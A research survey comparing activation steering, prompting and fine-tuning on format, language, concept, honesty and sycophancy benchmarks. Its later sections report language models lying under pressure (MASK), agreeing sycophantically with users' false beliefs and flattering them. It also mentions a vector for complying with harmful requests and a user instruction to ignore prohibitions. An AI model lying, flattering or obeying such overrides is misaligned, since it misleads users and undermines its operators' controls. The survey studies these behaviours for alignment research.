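The sum, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the only options are an English word and an Italian one. At the start, the unsteered model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and strong steering reverses these, so the strength is about 1.8. After a few Italian words, the unsteered model might give 0.1 and 0.9, and the steered one 0.05 and 0.95. The strength drops to about 0.02 because the unsteered model would now continue in Italian anyway.

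In the experiments, the strength fell sharply after the first few tokens, and the method usually gave the best trade-off between control and perplexity. Perplexity has the weakness described above, and the study used only one model.

Combined vectors did less well in a larger test. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried to steer models to answer English questions briefly in nine other languages. They used two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each vector worked best at a different depth. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they steered language at layer 6 and length at layer 14.

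The combined vectors generally scored below a prompt asking for both things, and their results varied more across languages. This is fairly strong evidence for prompting, because Kang and colleagues tuned the vectors more. They tried 20 combinations of layer and strength for each vector, but only three wordings for each instruction.

They suggest that the vectors for language and length interfere because they point in slightly similar directions in later layers. In support of this, language vectors combined well with a vector for complying with harmful requests, which was closer to perpendicular to them. That combination beat prompting on all four models. But safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so prompting is at a disadvantage here that it doesn't have when the user wants a short answer.

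The length score has a flaw as well:

conciseness = 1 − min(steered length / baseline length, 1)

An answer cut from 200 tokens to 50 scores 0.75, and one cut to two tokens scores 0.99. The judge model's relevance rating is the only check on answers that are too short to be useful. Kang and colleagues present as a success one reply to a question about how vaccines protect people and what herd immunity is. The reply says, in ungrammatical German, that vaccines protect against infections and that no infection means no illness and no pain, but it never mentions herd immunity.

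*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports that trained tokens controlled behaviours that a program can verify better than written instructions and other steering methods did, with similar response quality. The method adds artificial tokens to the model's input, one for each behaviour and one that means "and", and trains their vectors without changing the model itself. Combining the tokens with written instructions improved control further, and the gains were larger on larger models.

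This is the strongest result here against written instructions. The tokens enter through the input and need training, so it does not show that ordinary steering vectors beat written instructions. A fair comparison would use an instruction also optimised for each behaviour.

### Hitting a target without changing anything else

Most of these studies measure whether a behaviour increased. A user who wants slightly simpler text also cares whether the change was the right size and whether anything else changed. Chang and colleagues measured both by placing each text in a "goal space" with four dimensions, each running from 0 to 1: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length.

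Suppose a text starts at 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants the difficulty raised to 0.7 and the formality left alone. The model's rewrite lands at 0.6 for both. Three numbers describe the result:

- **Steering error** is the distance between the rewrite and the target. Here it is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32.
- **Miscalibration** is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. The rewrite falls 0.1 short of a change of 0.4, which gives 0.25.
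- **Orthogonality** measures side effects. It is the unwanted movement divided by the total movement, here 0.3 / 0.42 ≈ 0.71.

This rewrite would be mostly successful by an ordinary measure of reading difficulty, even though the text's formality increased as much as its difficulty.

Real models make this mistake often. On 2,048 rewriting requests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had a median orthogonality of 0.72. When asked to make a text harder to read, it tended to make it more formal too. Its median error was 0.40 when the user wanted both changes, but 0.54 when the user wanted text that was harder to read and less formal, or easier to read and more formal.

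Chang and colleagues tried three remedies on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. More detailed prompts reduced median miscalibration from 0.67 to 0.44 at best, but side effects remained severe.

The second remedy, best-of-N sampling, generates N answers and keeps the one with the smallest error. With four attempts, the small model's median error was 0.404, better than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one. Further gains required many more attempts, since doubling the number never reduced the error by more than 0.031. The method needs a scorer that can pick the best answer, so it suits checkable behaviours especially well.

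The third was fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a smaller steering error. For this test, Chang and colleagues kept only reading difficulty and formality, and asked the model to change one at a time. The table shows averages over 1,024 requests about texts not used in training.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
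| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training, one attempt | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Fine-tuning reduced the error by 60% and did better than 128 attempts by the original model. However, the original model was a weak baseline. On average, it came hardly any closer to the requested change than an unedited copy of the text, which has a miscalibration of exactly 1. The original model simply copied the text in 13% of cases, and fine-tuning eliminated this.

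Training did not reduce side effects. In the paper's table, orthogonality rose slightly with training, from 0.147 to 0.160. The paper's text gives 0.121 after training, but the table lists that figure for best-of-128 sampling. Rewarding the model only for avoiding side effects lowered orthogonality to 0.025, but miscalibration rose to 1.46, which is worse than copying the input text.

Chang and colleagues also conclude that training made difficulty and formality easier to control separately. The gap in side effects between requests to move both in the same direction and requests to move them in opposite directions shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. This was mainly because side effects got worse on the easier, same-direction requests, where orthogonality (lower is better) rose from 0.216 to 0.322. On the opposite-direction requests, it only fell from 0.330 to 0.317.

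The reward and the final score also used the same formulas. A model can raise its Flesch-Kincaid grade by writing longer sentences, so some of the improvement may come from learning to satisfy the formula. Human readers would have to confirm that the texts really became harder to read or more formal.

### Which comparisons exist

The table shows which method won each comparison at steering strengths that leave the text readable. An empty cell means these studies don't establish which method is better. The last column is empty because none of the studies compared a steering vector with a fine-tuned model.

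| Behaviour | Scorer | Instruction or vector? | Instruction alone or with a vector? | Prompting or fine-tuning? | Vector or fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Program | Instruction | With a vector, on one of four models | | |
| Length | Sentence or token count | Instruction, if the language must change too | With a vector, on Phi-3 | | |
| Banned words | Program | | With a vector, on one of two models | | |
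| Formality | Formula | | | Fine-tuning | |
| Reading level | Formula or trained model | Tie for simpler text, instruction for harder text | With a vector | Fine-tuning | |
| Topic | Word lists and a topic model | Tie | With a vector | | |

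## Do benchmarks scored by a judge model rank the methods in the same order?

Benchmarks scored by a judge model rank the methods differently. When the judge scores how well a method works a given concept into a model's answers, prompting usually wins and difference-in-means scores far lower, even though difference-in-means controlled Llama's output language better than prompting did. Better-trained vectors have since closed much of the gap, but they beat prompting only on the smallest model or while causing larger side effects.

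### AxBench

AxBench tests whether a method can bring a concept into answers to ordinary requests that usually have nothing to do with it. Wu and colleagues took the concepts, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos", from Neuronpedia, a website with short, mostly machine-written descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four tasks, which cover two layers in each of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

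Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) ran the same test in *Steering LLMs?* and give an example of a good result. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, which combine to 1.5 out of 2.

The table averages the AxBench scores over the two layers.

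| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Classifier vector | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Simple trained vector | 0.04 | 0.02 |

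Prompting has a clear lead only on the larger model and ties with LoReFT on the smaller one. Which category comes second depends on how we classify LoReFT. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, but it trains a small change to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. If we call it activation steering, activation steering comes second and beats both kinds of fine-tuning.

As in *CLaS-Bench*, a method can recognise a behaviour but fail to produce it. AxBench also measures how reliably each method scores texts that contain the concept higher than texts that don't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Difference-in-means scored 0.942 and the classifier 0.940, both slightly above a prompted model's 0.929, but the classifier vector was almost useless for steering.

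### Better training and better features

The simple trained vector came last in AxBench, but its training objective can work well. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, a vector trained to make answers with the concept more probable scored 0.02. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained the same kind of vector with the same objective and scored 0.79. This later work varied the steering strength at random during training and searched much more widely for good training settings.

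Their new objective, RePS, raised the score to 0.89. It uses pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept (y₁) and one without (y₀). With the vector added, training tries to increase this difference:

Δ = (β / length of y₁) × log p(y₁) − (1 / length of y₀) × log p(y₀)

Dividing by length avoids penalising answers for having more tokens. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the original model assigns a low probability to the answer with the concept, as it usually does when an answer about finance has to mention enzymes. A second term reverses the preference when the vector's direction is removed from the activations, so the same vector can also suppress the concept.

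The table uses the better of the two layers for each Gemma 2 model.

| Model | Prompt | Difference-in-means | Trained vector, old objective | Trained vector, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.08 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.49 | not tested | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.55 | not tested | 1.23 | 1.27 |

RePS beats the prompt only on the smallest model, and only at one of the two layers tested. At the other layer it scores 0.61 against the prompt's 0.73. The higher scores on Gemma 3 reflect more than model size, since those models could write up to 768 tokens instead of 128 and their vectors were trained on improved data.

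That improvement addressed a possible unfairness in AxBench. For mathematical concepts, AxBench trained its methods on mathematics problems but tested them on general requests. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that this mismatch hurt the trained methods but not prompting, which needs no training.

Sparse autoencoders also scored higher with a different implementation. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag, filtered out those unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, features from several forums scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA, about 0.6. Random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored about as badly as AxBench had reported.

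LoRA's score comes from the original, more awkward concepts, so it is not directly comparable. Prompting also scored higher on the simpler tags, so LoRA might have too, and prompting still beat the features. The selection also favours concepts that have a good feature, while a user who needs a particular concept may not find a feature for it. The same approach did not steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model well.

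A low AxBench score is therefore evidence about one implementation and its settings. It is much weaker evidence that the underlying idea doesn't work.

### Concepts that a program can check

Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested 20 rule-based concepts, such as including multiple telephone numbers, answering only in Chinese and using only lowercase letters. Small programs scored these from 0 to 2, while a judge model still rated relevance and fluency. The Chinese check gives 2 if langdetect identifies the answer as Chinese and 0 otherwise. The lowercase check gives twice the share of words in lowercase.

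Some checks are looser than the rules they test. An answer gets full marks for a single telephone number, or for one passive verb when the rule is to use only passive sentences. But the study used these rules only to test suppression, where the user asks for the behaviour and the method has to prevent it. The concept score is then 2 minus the program's score, so a loose check becomes a harsh one, and one passive verb or one blank line between paragraphs reduces the whole answer's score to 0. Vectors did poorly on both of these rules, and the scoring may be part of the reason.

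The next table compares the RePS vector with a prompt that forbids the behaviour and comes before the user's request. For Gemma 2, it again uses the better layer.

| Model | AxBench concepts, judge: prompt | AxBench concepts, judge: vector | Rules, program: prompt | Rules, program: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.40 | 1.21 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.45 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
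| Gemma 3 12B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The order of the methods reverses on all four models, but the concepts changed along with the scorer, so we can't tell whether the scorer caused the reversal. A model can easily leave casinos out of an answer about finance, whereas many answers contain paragraph breaks by default. Having the judge also rate the rule-based concepts would have separated the two explanations.

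The prompt's position also affects its score. Putting the prohibition after the user's request raised the prompt's score on the 9-billion-parameter model from 0.92 to 1.22, above the vector's.

Vectors have a clearer advantage when users try to override the prohibition, because a vector is not an instruction that a user can tell the model to ignore. When the user's message told the 27-billion-parameter model to ignore such instructions, the prompt placed first scored 0.28, compared with 0.73 for the vector.

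### SteerScope

SteerScope, released in October 2026, measures side effects much more broadly than AxBench. Its paper, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), compares 23 methods on 15 metrics, using the same two Gemma 2 models. One metric rates how clearly the concept appears, and eleven measure side effects. The other three measure how well a method works in other languages, how much training data it needs and how much its results depend on the choice of examples.

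The eleven side-effect metrics cover relevance, fluency, exam questions, mathematics, language understanding, instruction-following, truthfulness, social bias and safety. Seven use answer keys or programs instead of a judge. SteerScope divides each metric's loss relative to the unsteered model by the length of that metric's scale, then averages the results. A combined side effect of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the scale.

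Yang and colleagues tested adjustable methods at up to 14 strengths and plotted the concept score against the combined side effect. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt on either model without causing larger side effects. One of these methods, A-PSR, a version of the method in *Steer Like the LLM* that acts at every layer, beat prompting on AxBench's own combined score. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

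The result also holds when the eleven metrics are weighted unequally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no method beat the prompt on both measures. When the weights favoured only a few metrics, that share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

This shows that no method beats prompting on both measures at once. Prompting may not always be the best choice, though, because someone who needs a very strong effect might accept A-PSR's side effects. The table gives results for 50 concepts and English requests on the smaller model, in points on the judge's scale from 0 to 2.

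| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompt with fixed wording | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Difference-in-means has the smallest gain in the table and the largest loss of fluency. When the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, its gain in concept stayed at 0.31, but its losses of relevance and fluency roughly doubled. It kept 46% of its improvement in the combined AxBench score, while the written prompt kept all of its own.

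### How well judges agree with people

AxBench and SteerScope both use GPT-4o-mini to judge concept, relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues report that AxBench compared the judge's ratings with those of five people, who each rated 30 outputs. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the people, and 0.57 among the people themselves.

The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was fairly low in both cases. The 30 outputs came from six methods, so each person saw only about five per method, too few to detect a bias towards one of them.

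*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement between a judge model and a human. Llama 3.3 70B labelled steered outputs as normal, related to the target concept or corrupted, and it agreed with a human annotator on 94% of 102 outputs.

The judge had labelled half of those outputs corrupted, and nonsense is easy to recognise. The published figures imply six disagreements, four of them among the 25 outputs the judge had labelled normal. Agreement was about 90% on the 51 outputs the judge considered readable. On a benchmark with fewer corrupted outputs, agreement would probably be below 94%.

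There was only one annotator, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. Gao and colleagues also don't break the result down by steering method, so we can't tell whether the judge's errors affect all methods equally. Their judge and labels differ from AxBench's, so the figure isn't evidence that GPT-4o-mini, the AxBench judge, is reliable.

Individual cases suggest some specific weaknesses:

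- **Indirect expression.** Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model towards "training" and got a drawing made of the word "hypertrophy", the technical term for muscle growth. The judge gave it 0 for the concept. It also gave 0 for "spain" to a piece of code with a comment in Spanish.
- **Length.** Wu, Yu and colleagues got high scores when they trained without the marker that ends an answer. They suspect that the judge prefers longer answers.
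- **Relevance.** SteerScope's judge considers only whether the topic matches, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness". In Jørgensen and Hansen's test, a request for names for a channel about applying to graduate school produced a list of dinosaur names. The judge gave it full marks for relevance.

Jørgensen and Hansen also ran a small trial with Danish students, who rated some aspects more generously than GPT-4o-mini did. The trial showed no clear bias towards any method, but one this small could easily have missed it.

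### Why the language results look different

In CLaS-Bench, difference-in-means beat prompting on Llama and nearly matched it on Aya Expanse. In AxBench, it scored only about a third as high as prompting on the smaller model and less than a quarter as high on the larger one.

Weak prompts could explain part of the result on Llama, but they can't explain most of the gap on these benchmarks. CLaS-Bench used short, fixed instructions, while AxBench had a language model write a prompt for each concept. In SteerScope, the fixed wording raised concept scores less than model-written prompts did and reduced relevance nearly three times as much. But even the fixed wording did far better than difference-in-means there.

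**The kind of concept** is a more likely explanation for the vector's weakness. A constant push works unusually well for output language, but a casino reference belongs in only a few places in an answer about finance, and pushing towards it at every token damages the rest. Simpler concepts seem to help. Jørgensen and Hansen got better results with forum tags, although they also changed how they selected features. A direct test would compare common and rare concepts using the same vectors, prompts and judge.

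AxBench's training examples may also have produced poor vectors. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers that contained the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the others in response to different requests, so the difference between the averages also reflects differences in author and subject. SteerScope had one model write both answers to each request, which removed this problem, but difference-in-means still did badly. AxBench also tested only two layers per model, whereas *CLaS-Bench* searched for a good layer. On the larger Gemma, difference-in-means scored 0.32 at one layer and 0.16 at the other, so a wider search might have helped.

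Judge bias is probably too small to explain the whole gap. In the SteerScope table, difference-in-means raises the concept score about a third as much as the written prompt does. If the two were equally effective, the judge would have to miss about two-thirds of the vector's effect and none of the prompt's. Missed concepts also can't explain why the vector reduces fluency. Bias could still change the ranking when scores are closer, as with RePS and prompting on the smallest model.

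**The choice of model** can reverse the ranking of methods even within one benchmark, as *CLaS-Bench* shows. On AxBench, prompting improved by about half from the smaller Gemma 2 to the larger one, while difference-in-means did not improve. AxBench and SteerScope tested only Gemma models and *CLaS-Bench* tested none, so it differs from the other two in both the models and the behaviours tested. Running both kinds of test on the same models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the behaviours.

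## How are honesty and sycophancy scored, and what has steering done to them?

Researchers score honesty and sycophancy by comparing a model's answers under different conditions, for example with and without a reason to lie. Steering vectors have improved these scores, sometimes by more than 20 points. However, one vector that removed most sycophantic agreement also made a model less willing to confirm that the Earth is round, which an ordinary sycophancy score would not have shown.

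### How MASK scores honesty

Many honesty tests don't measure what the model believes. TruthfulQA, which steering studies often use, contains questions that invite common misconceptions and scores whether the answers are true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that tests like this mostly measure accuracy, since a model with more factual knowledge scores higher without being any more honest.

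Their benchmark, MASK, has 1,500 examples. Most ask about a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The scoring has three steps:

1. The model answers a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to state something false. Separately, it answers three neutral questions about the same fact, plus two indirect ones if the answer is yes or no.
2. A judge model reads each response and extracts the answer it commits to, if any.
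3. A program compares these answers. If the model's neutral answers agree with each other but its answer under pressure contradicts them, it has lied.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure prompt, which include requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and defend an earlier false answer. In one kind, the system prompt supplies the facts, so there is no belief to elicit.

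Only the comparison in the last step is objective. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. MASK doesn't check whether the model intended to deceive, although the definition of lying requires intent. The scenario writers built that intent into the prompts. They avoided claims of new evidence, which might change what the model believes. The test also ignores lies of omission.

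MASK separates honesty from knowledge. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of answers that are lies, so an evasive answer counts as much as a truthful one. If a model lies in 40 of 100 cases, evades in 30 and tells the truth in 30, it scores 60%. A steering vector that turns 20 of the lies into evasions raises the score to 80%, although the model still tells the truth in 30 cases.

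### Steering models towards honesty

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) achieved the largest gains on MASK in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. To find a direction, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as overlooking a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. They used one system prompt to tell the model to report truthfully and another to tell it to deflect. They then trained a classifier on the activations from the two sets of answers and took the steering vector from it.

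They applied this vector in three ways. The fixed method adds the same amount of it to every token. The other two, like LiSeCo in the language experiments, change only the tokens that the classifier places on the wrong side of its boundary. Target projection moves such a token to a set point on the honest side, while mirror projection reflects it across the boundary. With the boundary at 5 and a strength of 1, mirror projection moves a token at 3 to 7, but a token at 4.9 only to 5.1.

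The table shows results on their own test, on MASK and on MMLU's exam questions. In their own test, the model had a system prompt with instructions to deflect, and a judge model rated its honesty from 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama, own test | Llama, MASK (%) | Llama, MMLU (%) | Qwen, own test | Qwen, MASK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6 | 82.2 | 31 | 63.2 |
| Fixed vector | 75 | 77.1 | about 69 | 80 | 78.8 |
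| Target projection | 77 | 81.2 | 65.8 | 66 | 78.4 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 75.5 | 78.9 | 54 | 76.0 |

Herbster and colleagues chose the layers and strengths on their own scenarios and kept them for MASK, so tuning to MASK can't explain the gains there. On each model, the three methods also rank in the same order on both honesty tests, although the gaps between them are much smaller on MASK.

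Damage to the model is a more serious concern. On Llama, target projection gained the most on MASK but lost 16 points on MMLU. If steering also makes the answers to the neutral questions inconsistent, MASK records the model as having no belief, which again counts as not lying. Herbster and colleagues report only the overall honesty score, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from truthful answers. The Qwen results are more convincing because target and mirror projection both stayed within about 2.5 points of the original MMLU score, though some of the gain there could also be evasion.

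Steering towards true answers on TruthfulQA has a similar side effect. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that it lowered scores on reasoning questions by drawing the model's attention away from the few tokens it relied on most. Removing the parts of the steering vector that caused this made the drop in scores five to seven times smaller and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

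Herbster and colleagues also tested honesty without a judge, using a version of the game Among Us in which two impostors have to deceive the other players to win. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with target projection and to 80% with mirror projection. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty, saying that neither method measurably reduces the model's abilities. But they also report that target projection lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points with the same vector. A less capable impostor would also lose more often, so the 80% is better evidence of an effect on honesty than the 95%.

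On the test used to evaluate the vectors, models scored higher when asked for honesty than when steered. With the truthful system prompt and no vector, Llama scored 93 and Qwen 94. The comparison is not direct, because steering was tested on the harder task of overriding an instruction to deflect. Still, a developer who controls the system prompt should start by asking for honesty.

A steering vector could be more useful when the dishonesty comes from training. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. A vector from the original model then raised the score to 79.4% with target projection and 74.6% with mirror projection.

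Herbster and colleagues did not test fine-tuning for honesty. They cite an earlier study by Rowan Wang and colleagues, published by Anthropic, in which fine-tuning improved honesty more than steering did. Steering reduced dishonesty by only 15% in that study, while Herbster and colleagues report a reduction of about 60% for target projection on Llama. They attribute the larger reduction to better training data and a search for the right layer. Fine-tuning might still beat the improved vectors, since nobody has compared them on the same model.

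### How researchers score sycophancy

To tell sycophancy from honest agreement, researchers change what the user says and keep the question the same.

In early sycophancy tests, the user stated an opinion, for example on politics, and then asked for the model's. These questions have no correct answer, so a model that agreed may have given the same answer anyway. Later tests use questions with known answers. In the "Are you sure?" test, the user challenges the model's answer and the researcher records whether it changes. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) counts a change as sycophancy only if the answer goes from correct to incorrect, because the reverse is a desirable correction.

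*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophantic agreement precisely enough for a program to check. If a user says, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", and asks for the answer, a model that says 5 is agreeing sycophantically. If the user had claimed 6 and the model said 6, the agreement would be genuine. The main experiments include only questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no view, so ignorance doesn't explain a wrong answer. The paper also uses a trained classifier to measure sycophantic praise, such as "You are brilliant", which can accompany a right or a wrong answer.

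This is about as checkable as sycophancy gets, but it doesn't cover cases that have no answer key, such as when a model flatters a user's essay or endorses a bad plan.

### The first sycophancy vectors

Most of this work starts from contrastive activation addition. Panickssery and colleagues built a sycophancy vector from multiple-choice questions about opinions on language technology and politics. In one free-text example, a user suggested eating only dessert. Adding the vector to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 produced a reply that called this "a great idea", while subtracting it produced a reply that advised against it.

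The multiple-choice results were much weaker. The table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model gave to the sycophantic answer on 50 questions.

| System prompt | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Encourages sycophancy | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Discourages sycophancy | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy score in every row, when it should have raised it. Subtracting the vector reduced sycophancy by five to ten points, slightly more than the prompt discouraging sycophancy did. The corrigibility vector had a much larger effect on the same model.

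A post by Turner, one of the paper's authors, compares the vector with fine-tuning on the same data. The fine-tuning changed only the layer where the vector acted. These are the percentages of free-text answers from the 7-billion-parameter model that the judge model Claude 2 rated as sycophantic:

| Fine-tuning | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophancy | 6 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
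| None | 1 | 8 | 22 |
| Away from sycophancy | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The vector increased sycophancy more than fine-tuning did. Developers usually want to reduce sycophancy, but the test can't show which method does this better, because only 8% of answers were sycophantic to begin with. Fine-tuning lowered this to 2% and the vector to 1%. A commenter on the post made the same point, and Turner agreed that both methods had reached roughly zero.

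The format of the test also affects the comparison. The fine-tuned models chose the intended letter on more than 95% of new multiple-choice questions, but the trained behaviour carried over much less to free text. The post also reports that putting examples of sycophantic answers in the prompt had almost no effect on the 7-billion-parameter model. Such examples are a weak baseline for prompting, since Panickssery and colleagues had found that they worked less well than system prompts.

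### Answers that move the wrong way

An average score can improve even if steering pushes many individual answers in the wrong direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens with contrastive activation addition. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality, ethical and political attitudes, and potentially dangerous behaviour.

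The measure for each question was the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its raw score for the other answer. If steering lowers this difference, it has moved the model the wrong way on that question. Suppose the difference rises by 3 on six questions and falls by 1 on four. The average difference rises by 1.4, although steering moved the model the wrong way on 40% of the questions.

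About a third of all questions did so. Braun's (2025) thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a range of 29% to 43%, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. The share varied much more between behaviours, from 3% to 50%. At 50%, the vector has no consistent direction of effect.

These figures may overstate the harm to users, because steering can push the model the wrong way on a question without changing its answer. They also come from one small model's answer letters, which are an unreliable guide to what it writes in free text.

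The explanation probably applies more widely. A steering vector is an average of activation differences, so it suits most questions and steers reliably when those differences point in similar directions, but suits few questions when they point in many. Braun and colleagues tried seven types of training prompt, some with explicit instructions and worked examples, but none solved this problem or was clearly better than the others.

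### Sycophancy or agreement in general?

A vector meant to reduce sycophancy could simply make the model disagree more often with everyone, including users who are right. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether separate vectors can control sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They built the vectors with difference-in-means and applied them to three models at a fixed strength, one layer at a time. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points. The last column gives the change in whichever of the other two behaviours moved more.

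| Model | Target | Change in target | Largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
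| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise are separate behaviours, and that each can change without the others. The evidence is good for praise but weaker for the two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly all correct claims and almost no incorrect ones. They then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down.

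A single vector for general agreement would have produced the same pattern. Adding it would raise sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement at its maximum, while subtracting it would lower genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement near zero.

A harder test on Qwen3 30B partly avoids this problem. It paired TruthfulQA questions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport, with an answer suggested by the user. Before steering, 49.8% of the model's answers agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with a true claim, so genuine agreement had room to rise. The sycophancy vector changed its target about 4.5 times as much as it changed anything else, and the genuine-agreement vector about 2.9 times as much. This supports some separation between the two behaviours, though less than the main experiment suggests.

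In five-turn conversations where the user keeps pressing a false belief, the sycophancy vector made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier. The genuine-agreement vector had almost no effect on when the model gave in. Both results are again about making a model more sycophantic, so they don't show that the sycophancy vector can safely make it less sycophantic.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) directly tested a reduction in sycophancy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was given opposing statements on 25 topics, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats", in separate conversations. The prompt asked it to act as a friend in a casual chat and to answer yes or no before explaining. A program classified the answers, and its labels matched those of human readers about 95% of the time.

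Testing both sides of a topic shows whether the model has a view of its own. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and usually rejected the opposite claim, which suggests a consistent view rather than sycophancy. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs, it mostly agreed with both sides, and Buchan counted these topics as showing sycophancy.

The steering vector was the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement. At a strength of 2, it cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. Agreement also fell by 14% on true statements that had started at a similar rate (96%), and by 20% across all six topics with a firm scientific answer. The model became less likely to affirm that the Earth is round or that the Moon landing was real.

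This vector would have looked like a success on a single sycophancy score, because of its 89% reduction on the sycophantic topics. Adding false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, would not have exposed the problem, because the model accepted fewer than 6% of them before steering and still rejected them afterwards. Only the true statements could expose it, because the model usually agreed with them before steering and the vector could wrongly reduce that agreement.

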